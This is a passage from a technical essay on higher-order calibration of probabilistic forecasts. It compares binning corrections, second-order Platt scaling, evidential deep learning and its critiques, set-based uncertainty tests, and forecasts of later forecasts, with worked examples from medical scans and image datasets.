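The remedy is to multiply the irreducible part by k/(k − 1), which gives 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.5, and subtract the result from the total. The corrected value equals the rate at which pairs of readings disagree. The correction also works for more than two outcomes, since the disagreement rate among labels drawn with replacement from a snapshot is too low by the same factor. It fails only when k = 1, because a single reading leaves no pairs to compare.

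Shannon entropy has no exact correction of this kind. For an ambiguous scan with a true entropy of 1 bit, the entropy calculated from raw shares averages 0.5 bits with two readings and 0.83 bits with five.

### Results on photographs and faces

Ahdritz and colleagues tested bin-by-bin correction on CIFAR-10H, whose photographs show ten kinds of object and have at least 50 labels each. They trained a network on 45,000 other photographs with one label each, corrected it using half of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the other half. For each bin, they compared the irreducible Shannon entropy in the forecast with the average entropy of the annotators' labels.

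They also tested two methods that use no repeated labels. One was an ensemble of eight networks, and the other was an Epinet, a small network attached to the main one that takes a random vector as an extra input. Changing the vector changes the prediction, and they treated 50 such predictions as the forecast distribution.

| Method | Labels per case used for correction | Error in irreducible uncertainty | Accuracy |
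|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | None | 0.308 | 93.2% |
| Epinet | None | 0.307 | 90.0% |
| Binning | 1 | 0.501 | 91.2% |
| Binning | 2 | 0.307 | 91.2% |
| Binning | 5 | 0.158 | 91.2% |
| Binning | 10 | 0.088 | 91.2% |
| Binning | 50 | 0.026 | 91.2% |

More labels help, and with five, binning has half the ensemble's error. With two labels, binning does no better than the ensemble, but this comparison puts pairs at a disadvantage because the forecasts used raw shares, which understate the irreducible part most when there are few labels. Using Brier entropy and the correction for pairs would have removed this bias. The ensemble was also the most accurate method, and we could bin and correct its forecasts too.

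The absolute size of the errors is harder to trust. With one label per photograph, every snapshot is unanimous, so a binned forecast's estimate of irreducible entropy is always zero. Its average error should then equal the average true entropy, which Ahdritz and colleagues put at 0.17, far below the error of 0.501.

A mix-up of units can't explain this, because even if the 0.17 is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, it is only 0.25 in bits. The one-label row might describe something else, such as the network's own forecast treated as certain, but the two-label error of 0.307 would still be too high. On average, the entropy of raw shares lies between zero and the true entropy, so that error should also be below 0.25, apart from sampling noise. The standard deviation given for the true entropy, 1.2, can't be right either. With ten classes, entropy is at most 3.32 bits, so if its mean is 0.17,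 its standard deviation is at most 0.73.

One possible explanation is that the errors are averaged over bins instead of images. That would give more weight to small bins with a lot of disagreement, but Ahdritz and colleagues describe an average over all images. The table is therefore better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the size of their errors.

The same check holds on FER+, a set of about 36,000 small grayscale photographs of faces, each with ten labels for the emotion it shows. The average true entropy is about 0.6 nats, and the one-label error is 0.615. Ahdritz and colleagues used this dataset to compare binning with direct training on snapshots.

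| Labels per case | Error, direct training | Error, binning | Accuracy, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 0.418 | 0.349 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.217 | 82.3% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 0.139 | 81.9% |
| 10 | not tested | 0.041 | – |

Binning has a smaller error than direct training with two or more labels per face, and at four labels its error is 0.139, against 0.355 for direct training. Binning needed repeated labels for only half the test set, about 1,800 faces, while direct training needs them for the whole training set, about 28,800. Direct training's error barely fell from three labels to four, when the number of classes rose from 220 to 715. Direct training raised the accuracy slightly, whereas binning left it at 80.2%.

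However, Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the two methods may partition the faces differently. A more informative model can have a larger measured error because its partition is finer, so the gap may partly reflect the partitions.

The ten-label result also looks better than it should, because the experiment treats the ten labels of each face as its true distribution. Like any snapshot of ten, these labels would understate the irreducible Brier uncertainty of the whole annotator population by a tenth, and an error computed from the same labels can't show this. On CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 labels per photograph, the corresponding shortfall is at most 2%.

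### Second-order Platt scaling

Binning treats forecasts of 0.64 and 0.66 as unrelated if a bin boundary falls between them. Platt scaling, a standard way to correct single probabilities, instead fits a smooth curve from a model's scores to the observed frequencies. Ciosek and colleagues extend it to forecasters of yes-or-no outcomes that report a mean m and a variance σ², such as those of an ensemble's predictions.

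For each report s = (m, σ²), let η₁(s) be the average true probability among the cases that receive it and η₂(s) the average squared true probability. We can estimate both from pairs. The second-order calibration error is

E|η₁(s) − m| + E|η₂(s) − (m² + σ²)|.

For example, suppose a forecaster in scenario 2 reports a mean of 0.5 and no variance. The mean is correct, but the report implies that two readings will both be 1 on a quarter of the scans. They are both 1 on half of the scans, so the error is 0.25.

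The method first adds noise to the reports. It replaces each reported mean m with a new mean t, drawn from a bell-shaped density centred on m and proportional to sech((t − m)/h), where sech(u) = 2/(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ) and h is the bandwidth. It independently adds noise to the variance in the same way, keeping the mean between 0 and 1 and the variance between 0 and 1/4. Away from these limits, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.6h, or 0.025 for h = 1/64.

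The noise smooths η₁ and η₂, because each noisy report could have come from a range of original reports, and its η₁ is a weighted average over that range. Many kinds of noise would do this, but noise with a sech density also makes η₁ and η₂ analytic near the real line, so a polynomial can approximate them with an error that falls exponentially as its degree rises. They are analytic there because the weighted average is a fraction, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that its denominator is never zero for complex numbers close to the real line. The proof doesn't work for Gaussian noise, because the denominator might then have complex zeros.

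The second step uses least squares to fit two polynomials in the noisy m and σ². One estimates η₁ by predicting the first reading. The other estimates η₂ by predicting the product of the two readings, which is 1 only if both are 1.

The last step replaces each noisy report with

new mean = η₁, new variance = η₂ − η₁².

Suppose a report has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.02, and the polynomials give estimates of 0.55 for η₁ and 0.40 for η₂. The corrected report has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.40 − 0.55² = 0.0975. Since true probabilities lie between 0 and 1, their average square must lie between η₁² and η₁. If the estimate of η₂ falls outside this range, the method moves it to the nearer limit before computing the variance.

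If the polynomials were exact, the new reports would be perfectly second-order calibrated. Every old report that leads to the new mean 0.55 belongs to cases with an average true probability of 0.55, so all of these cases together have that average too. The same holds for the average square. With n pairs, the expected error of the corrected forecaster is of order

(log n)^(3/2)/√n.

The logarithms arise because the polynomials' degree must grow like log n. Each polynomial has two variables, so it has about (log n)² coefficients, and the proof adds another factor of log n to control all of them at once.

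Ciosek and colleagues also prove that any method of estimating a noisy forecaster's second-order error from n pairs has a worst-case inaccuracy of at least 1/(128√n). Their proof uses a single case whose true probability is either 1/16 or 1/16 + 1/(16√n). No method can reliably distinguish these two probabilities from n pairs, but the forecaster's calibration error differs between them. It is not known whether the extra logarithms are necessary.

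The rate describes what happens as n grows, and its constants are very large. For 50,000 pairs and h = 1/16, the theory requires polynomials of degree 442 in each variable, with almost 200,000 coefficients, or about four per pair. The explicit bound on the estimation error is then above 200, although the error can never exceed 9/4. In practice, the researchers limited the degree to 44 for this bandwidth and used a standard penalty on large coefficients, so their experiments don't test the exact procedure in the theorem.

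The method has a narrower aim than binning because it calibrates only a mean and a variance. It would give the same report to groups A and B, which share both. Its guarantee applies to the noisy forecaster, not the original one, so a hospital has to add the noise every time it uses the forecaster, and the same scan can get a different forecast each time. More noise makes the polynomials easier to fit but mixes cases that the original model had separated. With extreme noise, every scan would get nearly the same corrected report, which would be calibrated but useless. Ciosek and colleagues recommend the largest h that doesn't noticeably reduce the forecaster's performance on separate data.

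### Tests of second-order Platt scaling

In the first of four experiments, Ciosek and colleagues estimated the calibration error of a noisy ensemble of five networks on artificial data, where they could compute the true value. With ten times as many pairs, the polynomial method's estimation error fell about fivefold, compared with two- to fourfold for binning and for a method that averages over nearby reports. The polynomial method was the most accurate at every sample size from 500 to 50,000.

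The second experiment used a deliberately poor ensemble of 20 networks trained on the same 24 examples. Its reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance among cases with the same noisy report. After correction with 20,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.74 and the calibration error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.04. The correction can use the reported mean as well as the reported variance, and the true variance may depend on both, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the networks' disagreement was informative.

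The third shows why the size of the variance matters, not just the ranking. In a simulated clinic, referring a patient with true probability p to a panel of specialists has a net benefit of 2(p − 0.5)² − 0.06. All borderline patients have a mean forecast near 0.5. For some, p is about 0.5, so a referral loses about 0.06. The rest belong to a hidden subtype with p near 0.12 or 0.88, and referring them gains about 0.23.

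The original forecaster reports a variance of 0.06 for the hidden subtype, when the true figure is about 0.145. It still ranks these patients above the others, and a clinic that refers whenever the expected gain is positive makes the right choices. But the reported variance implies an expected gain of 2 × 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.06. If a clinic has few places and refers only patients with an expected gain above 0.1, it would refer none of them, even though their true expected gain is about 0.23. Methods that calibrated only the mean led to almost no referrals. Second-order Platt scaling corrected the variance and came close to the best possible results at every threshold.

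The last experiment used real labels, the workers' votes in the weather-sentiment dataset. An auditor with time to check 5% of the items wants to find those on which two new workers would disagree. Second-order Platt scaling found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 for the same regression on single outcomes and 49.8 for someone who knew the true probabilities.

However, only the votes were real. The researchers invented the forecaster's two scores so that both together could identify the ambiguous items but neither could alone. They also relabelled items at random so that the average revealed nothing, and used separate data to choose settings that made the improvement large. The result confirms that the method can find such a pattern, but not how often the reports of real models contain one. The routing experiments are a reason for caution, because separating the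 two uncertainties brought only weak gains there.

### More labels per case or more cases

A hospital that can collect 1,200 readings could ask two doctors to read each of 600 scans or ten doctors to read each of 120. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to formally analyze this trade-off, but we can work it out for Brier uncertainty in a simple case.

Take scans of which half are ambiguous and half are clear. The estimate of the irreducible part is twice the average disagreement rate over all pairs of readings of the same scan. It varies for two reasons. A sample may contain too many ambiguous scans or too few, and the readings of an ambiguous scan may happen to agree. More scans reduce both kinds of error, while more readings per scan reduce only the second. With k readings per scan, the variance of a single scan's disagreement rate is

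1/16 + 1/(4k(k − 1)).

The first term comes from the mix of scans and the second from the readings. Dividing by the number of scans, 1,200/k, gives the following standard errors for the irreducible part, whose true value is 0.5:

| Readings per scan | Number of scans | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 240 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.047 |
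| 50 | 24 | 0.102 |

Three readings per scan are best here, but anything from two to five is nearly as good. Fifty readings per scan, as in CIFAR-10H, would triple the standard error. If finding one more scan costs as much as five readings, four or five readings per scan are best. If every scan in the group is ambiguous, there is no mix to sample, so more readings per scan are always better. For the mean forecast, one reading on each of 1,200 scans would be the best use of the money.

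These calculations apply only to quantities that pairs of readings can determine. A hospital that needs the irreducible 0-1 loss or the whole distribution has to buy more than two readings per scan, as the example of groups A and B showed, but not for every scan. It can train the model on single readings, which are cheap and improve the model's ability to tell scans apart, and buy repeated readings for only a few hundred scans in each bin where its decisions depend on the spread.

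## What can be known from one outcome per case

A hospital can get a second reading of an X-ray because another doctor can look at the same scan. Most things people forecast give only one outcome per case. A patient recovers or doesn't, a borrower repays or defaults, and an election takes place once. Ahdritz and colleagues, who give health outcomes as an example, consider this limitation inherent to the task, since single outcomes can't distinguish the two X-ray scenarios. We can still test the mean of a forecast and sometimes show that its spread is too small, but to show that the spread is right, we need extra assumptions or something else to forecast.

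### Corrections to a single probability

The usual ways to recalibrate a model use one outcome per case and correct only one probability per case. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the outcomes. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds behind every forecast by the same constant, which makes an overconfident model's forecasts less extreme. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases, so a case with a higher original forecast never gets a lower corrected one. In both scenarios, all three methods leave the scans with a calibrated 50% forecast at 50%.

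Recalibrating each member of an ensemble changes the spread of their probabilities, but with one outcome per case, we can't tell whether the new spread is more accurate. Suppose one network gives every scan in a group a 0.2 probability of leading to a call for a cast, and another gives every scan 0.8. Dividing their log-odds by two moves these probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3 and reduces the variance from 0.09 to about 0.03. The mean stays at 0.5, so if half the scans lead to a call for a cast, both versions fit the outcomes equally well.

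The original spread had no better support. In a Bayesian model, it depends on the prior and the class of models, and in an ensemble, it depends on how differently the designer trains the members. Either spread may happen to match the true mixture, but training on single labels doesn't ensure that it does.

### Evidential networks

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network gives two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over the probability. The distribution has mean α/(α + β) and gets narrower as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is uniform from 0 to 1, while Beta(50, 50) is concentrated near 0.5.

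Some versions apply an ordinary loss to the mean. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) then have the same loss on every outcome, so training has no reason to prefer either. Other versions average the loss over the distribution. For the scaled Brier loss, a forecast with mean m and variance σ² then has a loss of

4(y − m)² + 4σ².

The second term penalises any spread, so training favours a forecast that puts all its weight on 0.5 for the 50% group. That forecast is correct in scenario 1 but is at Wasserstein distance 1 from the truth in scenario 2.

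To prevent this collapse, designers usually add a penalty for departing from the even spread, multiplied by a constant λ. For the logarithmic loss, we can work out the result exactly. If a share θ of the outcomes in a group are 1 and the network gives the whole group one forecast, the best forecast is

Beta(1 + θ/λ, 1 + (1 − θ)/λ).

| λ | Best forecast when θ = 0.5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.063 |
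| 0.1 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.002 |

The true variance is 0 in scenario 1 and 0.25 in scenario 2. Every positive λ gives a variance above 0 and no higher than 0.083, the variance of the even spread, so none gives the true value in either scenario. The formula doesn't depend on the number of cases, so more data of the same kind won't help.

### The case against learning the spread from a loss

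Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain why the difficulty does not come only from a poor choice of penalty. Ordinary training works because each outcome is drawn from the true probability, so a proper loss is lowest on average when the forecast equals that probability. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the same way would require observing probabilities drawn from that distribution. They argue that such data can't exist even in principle, because the true probability of a case is a constant. On this view, the distribution can only express a learner's belief about that constant, and the loss has to make the learner's output match that belief.

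They then state two minimal requirements, using repeated tosses of one coin. The learner's expected uncertainty should fall as the tosses accumulate, and in the limit the forecast should put all its weight on the coin's true probability. Averaging a Brier or logarithmic loss over the distribution fails the first requirement, because the forecast that minimizes the average has no spread, however few tosses there are. After three heads in four tosses, it puts all its weight on 0.75. Bengs and colleagues also prove that with the added penalty, too small a λ fails the first requirement and too large a λ fails the second. They concede that their proofs might not rule out some values in between, and that λ could shrink as the data grow. But the designer would then be choosing the learner's uncertainty instead of deriving it from the data.

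Their simulation is less damaging than they suggest. With 100,000 tosses and λ = 10, the best forecast had an entropy of 4.87 bits, compared with 9.97 for a uniform distribution. That corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.007, though they describe such forecasts as still far from certain. For λ of 1 or more, the entropy at large samples fell by about 1.66 bits with each tenfold increase in tosses, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian posterior. The simulation therefore seems to have applied the penalty once per dataset, although the loss they criticize applies it to every outcome. More troublingly, the spread was almost the same for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time, though the same number of tosses determines the second probability more precisely.

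Each case has only one true probability, but a level set contains many cases, so higher-order calibration has a real distribution of true probabilities to draw from. We can't observe those draws, but we can estimate the distribution's variance from pairs of outcomes for the same case. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a distribution over probabilities must be Bayesian and needs a prior. That is reasonable for uncertainty about a single constant, and for data with one outcome per case, but it doesn't follow when cases have repeated outcomes.

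A later paper by the same three researchers extends the argument to all losses. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider any loss ℓ(R, y) that depends on a reported distribution R and one outcome y. Someone whose belief has mean m expects a loss of

m·ℓ(R, 1) + (1 − m)·ℓ(R, 0).

When each case has only one outcome, the expected loss of a report depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean. Suppose one forecaster's belief, A, puts all its weight on a probability of 0.5, and another's, B, puts half on 0 and half on 1. Both beliefs have mean 0.5, so the two forecasters expect the same loss from any given report. No loss can therefore be strictly proper, because it would have to make A the better report for the first forecaster and B the better report for the second.

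One of their theorems goes further than this and is too strong as stated. It says that a loss can't even be proper if it is nearly continuous and is lower whenever the forecast gives a higher average probability to what happened. But the Brier loss of the mean meets both conditions and is proper, though not strictly. The proof requires a forecast whose mean is below a certain bound, and for the Brier loss that bound is half the mean, so no such forecast exists. The impossibility of a strictly proper loss doesn't depend on this theorem.

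### Tests of evidential learning and the replies

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, tested whether the output of evidential networks matches the variation in an ordinary network's predictions for a given case across training runs. They imagine training the ordinary network many times, each time on a new dataset of the same size.

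In their main simulation, the true probability rose along a curve from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back to 0.5. They trained ordinary networks on 100 new datasets to obtain the reference spread and compared it with the output of evidential networks trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 cases. Networks trained on the averaged loss gave almost no spread. The penalty widened the spread, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs outside the range of the data, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference. For networks trained on the loss of the mean, repeated runs on the same 1,000 cases gave very different values of α and β.

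Jürgens and colleagues say the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget", because λ fixes the total uncertainty the network can spread over its training cases. They prove that there is always a value of λ for which the forecast differs from the reference. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) derives an explicit formula for the best forecast and concludes from it that the forecast differs from the reference for any given λ.

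This reference differs from the true mixture. In scenario 2, an ordinary network that can't separate the clear scans would give them about 0.5 after every training run on a large dataset. The reference would then have almost no spread, and a network that matched it would be at distance 1 from the true mixture. A network can therefore match the reference poorly without failing at higher-order calibration. The training losses still fail at higher-order calibration, however, because they leave the spread undetermined, remove it, or make it depend on λ.

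Recent defences mostly accept the criticism and claim less for the method. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the network's output as a Bayesian posterior in which the designer chooses how much each observation counts. In the formula for the best forecast, λ = 0.01 amounts to 100 imaginary observations, however many real ones there are. The paper accepts that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data and calls it "distributional" uncertainty, separate from doubt about the model's parameters.

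Liu and colleagues' version scored 92.6 out of 100 when using its uncertainty estimate to separate photographs like those in its training data from pictures of house numbers, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier variant. As Jürgens and colleagues had already noted, this task requires only a good ranking of the images by uncertainty. Liu and colleagues also report that their uncertainty measure closely follows the variance and mutual information of the forecast. But all three come from the same output distribution and shrink as it narrows, so their agreement doesn't test the spread against anything outside the model.

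*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) acknowledges that minimizing a loss does not give the distribution the right shape. It uses evidential learning as a practical heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to keep the spread from collapsing. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the usual derivation with one from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for describing incomplete knowledge. A new derivation can make the method more coherent, but the labels still contain no more information about the true mixture than before.

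### Epistemic calibration

Single outcomes are enough to test the epistemic calibration that Hoarau proposes, which requires outcomes to occur as often as the mean forecast among cases that receive the same distribution. He uses this condition to prove what he calls an impossibility theorem. If a forecaster is epistemically calibrated, the spread of a forecast carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives, because every group with mean m has an outcome frequency of m, whatever its spread. The theorem also applies to higher-order calibrated forecasts, which meet Hoarau's condition, but their spread can still predict whether a second doctor will agree with the first, or how much an expert's answer is worth.

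A forecaster can pass this test and still fail higher-order calibration. One example starts with any calibrated single-probability forecaster f and tosses a coin for each scan. On heads, it puts all the weight on f(x). On tails, it puts a weight of f(x) on a probability of 1 and the rest on 0. The coin is independent of the scans and their outcomes, so outcomes still occur with frequency f(x) in both groups, and the forecaster is epistemically calibrated. But both groups have the same true mixture, so at least one of the two reports is wrong. For scans with f(x) = 0.5, the reports are at distance 1 from each other, so their errors add up to at least 1, whatever the true mixture is.

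To estimate the epistemic calibration error, Hoarau sorts cases into bins by the predictions of all the ensemble members. In each bin, he averages the squared gaps between the outcome frequency and each member's average prediction, then subtracts the average variance among the members. The error is the absolute value of this difference, averaged over the bins. If all the cases in a bin have identical forecasts, the difference equals the squared gap between the outcome frequency and the mean forecast.

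Real bins mix different forecasts, which biases the estimate. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, and two networks give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to half the scans and 0.6 and 0.4 to the rest. Outcomes occur half the time in both halves, so the true error is zero. If one bin contains all the scans, each network's average prediction is 0.5 and the squared gap is 0, but the average variance is 0.01, so the estimated error is 0.01. Narrower bins would remove this bias, and Hoarau proves that the estimate converges to the right value. But the bins divide a space with one dimension per ensemble member, and he acknowledges that the number of bins needed can grow exponentially.

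He turned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into ten yes-or-no tasks and used 100 bins for each. Random forests with 100 trees had the largest average error among the methods suited to the test, about 0.04. Their ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04, and a gap of that size in every group would contribute only 0.0016. Much of the reported error may therefore come from disagreement among the trees that the bins average away. Bayesian logistic regression did poorly because of a single task, recognising trucks, where its error was 0.24. Its error was 0.00 on the other nine. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did best.

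### Sets of probabilities

A forecaster can also report a set of plausible probabilities without weighting them. *probly* (2026) describes such credal sets as an alternative to distributions over probabilities. With a set, the forecaster makes the simpler claim that the true probability lies inside it.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, call the sets valid if every set contains the true probability for its case. Single outcomes can't establish validity, so the paper tests a consequence of it. If the sets are valid, picking the true probability from each one gives a calibrated forecaster. The test therefore checks whether any way of picking one probability from each set is calibrated in the ordinary sense. If none is, at least one set doesn't contain the true probability.

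The sets in their study contain all weighted averages of an ensemble's predictions. A small network learns which weights to use for each case by minimizing a proper loss plus a calibration penalty on separate data. The researchers then measure the calibration error of the resulting forecasts and compare it with the errors on outcomes simulated as if the forecasts were true. They reject the sets if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. On artificial data, the rate of false rejections was close to the chosen level but sometimes above it, because the network can fail to find calibrated weights even when they exist.

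They applied the test to ensembles of ten networks and to networks with random dropout. On CIFAR-10, it rejected both dropout versions of one network design and none of the other sets. One of the sets that passed came from a network with only 51% accuracy, which is possible because calibration doesn't require informative forecasts. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the result depended on how they measured calibration error. They rejected all six sets with one measure and only two with another.

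Sets can pass this test without containing any true probability. In the pool where 40% of scans have a true probability of 0.1, 40% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.9, a forecaster could give every scan the range from 0.40 to 0.45. These ranges pass because they all contain the base rate, 0.42, and always picking it is calibrated. The range from 0 to 1 is always valid, but it is useless. If a higher-order forecast has a calibrated mean, the range of its possible values also passes automatically, because it contains the mean. The test can catch bad sets, but single outcomes don't allow much more.

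### A minimum for the spread

Single outcomes can show that a forecast has too little spread. Take a level set with a 50% forecast and look for any recorded feature that divides it. If the outcome occurs in 30% of one half and 70% of the other, the true probabilities must vary, whatever they are case by case. More generally, if g is a more detailed forecaster that is calibrated within the level set, then

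Var(f*) = Var(g) + E[(f* − g)²],

so the variance of g is a minimum for the variance of the true probabilities. In this example the minimum is 0.04, and at least 0.16 of the total Brier uncertainty of 1 is reducible.

The only general maximum for the variance of the true probabilities is m(1 − m), where m is their mean, which gives 0.25 here. A better forecaster can raise the minimum, but failure to find one doesn't lower the maximum. Putting all the weight on 0.5 for these cases is certainly wrong, because it implies a variance of 0, which is below the minimum. Putting half the weight on 0 and half on 1 implies a variance of 0.25 and may be right.

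### Does a one-off event have a true probability?

A range of probabilities is harder to interpret when it comes from a person or a market than when it describes an X-ray. An X-ray's true probability is the share of all doctors who would call for a cast, but no such share exists for whether a particular government will fall this year. If a forecaster says "60%, but it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%", it isn't obvious what the range describes.

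The true probability f*(x) depends on what the record x contains. If the record contained every fact that determines the event, the true probability would be 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty would be reducible. If it contained only the forecaster's own forecast of 60%, and the forecaster were calibrated, the true probability would be 0.6, and none of the uncertainty would be reducible. Most people have in mind a record between these two, such as everything in the newspapers by a certain date. But a record that detailed describes only one event, so we can't get the event's probability from a frequency. We could assume that the world contains an objective chance of the event, or follow Savage in treating the probability as one person's opinion. Testing a forecaster's calibration over many questions requires neither view, so it doesn't settle which is right. But a range of probabilities has no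 testable meaning until the forecaster says what further information it refers to.

Disagreement among forecasters doesn't measure how much their probabilities could change with new information. If everyone on a panel reads the same news and says 50%, the panel shows no spread, even though an unpublished poll might move them all to 10% or 90%. A betting market doesn't measure this directly either, because a contract that pays 1 if the event happens has only one price, which is at best the mean forecast.

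### Forecasting a better-informed forecast

A distribution over probabilities can be tested if it describes the probability that a named, better-informed forecaster will state at a named later time, rather than an unobservable true probability. That probability could be the market price a week before an election, or a specialist's estimate after a further examination. Pearl's clinic patient fits this pattern, since the spread in the first forecast describes what the risk may be after the doctor's questions.

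We can observe the later probability q once per question, which gives us the kind of data that Bengs and colleagues found missing. If we replace f* with q in the definition of higher-order calibration, the condition becomes that the values of q have the distribution F among all questions with the same early forecast F. Strictly proper losses exist for forecasts of an observed number, so the impossibility result no longer applies to training and scoring.

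People rarely issue the same distribution hundreds of times, so a test has to pool different ones. For example, a forecaster could state an 80% range for the later probability on each of 500 questions, and about 400 of the later probabilities should fall inside their ranges. The share that falls inside has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A pooled test can miss errors that cancel out, such as ranges too wide in politics and too narrow in sport.

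If the later forecaster is calibrated within each group of questions that share an early forecast, then the mean of the early forecast is calibrated for the event itself, and waiting for the later forecast reduces the loss by G(m) − E[G(q)] on average. Someone who used the later information perfectly could reduce the average loss by at least that much.

Without that calibration, F can describe the later forecasts perfectly and still be misleading. In the next table, the event occurs in 20% of the questions in one half and 80% of those in the other. The later forecaster can tell the two halves apart, except in the last row. In every row, the early forecast correctly gives the distribution of the later one. Gains are measured in scaled Brier loss, relative to always forecasting 0.5.

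| What the later forecaster states | Gain implied by the early forecast | Gain from taking the later forecast at face value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 (calibrated) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 or 1 (overconfident) | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 (too cautious) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.5 (calibrated, uninformed) | 0 | 0 |

Single outcomes are enough to detect and correct the errors in the two middle rows, because those errors are failures of ordinary calibration. Calibration has to be checked within each group of questions that share an early forecast, which takes more data than checking the later forecaster's record as a whole. Recalibration can't remove the limit shown in the last row, where an early forecast with no spread is correct only because this particular forecaster will learn nothing, though someone else might.

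The date of the later forecast also matters. A forecast made after the event is always 0 or 1, so its distribution adds no information beyond the early mean, m. At earlier dates, the spread depends on how much news arrives between the two forecasts. If a market's price always equals the expected value of its next price, the expected squared price changes until the event is settled add up to m(1 − m). In the calibrated row of the table, this total is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes before the later forecast and 0.16 after it.

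A market could put a price on this spread. Suppose a contract pays the square of next month's price. If next month's price is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the contract pays 0.34 on average, and subtracting the square of today's price of 0.5 gives the variance, 0.09. This calculation assumes traders don't demand extra payment for risk. The contract also gives anyone who holds many of them a reason to push next month's price up, which would damage the calibration the method relies on.
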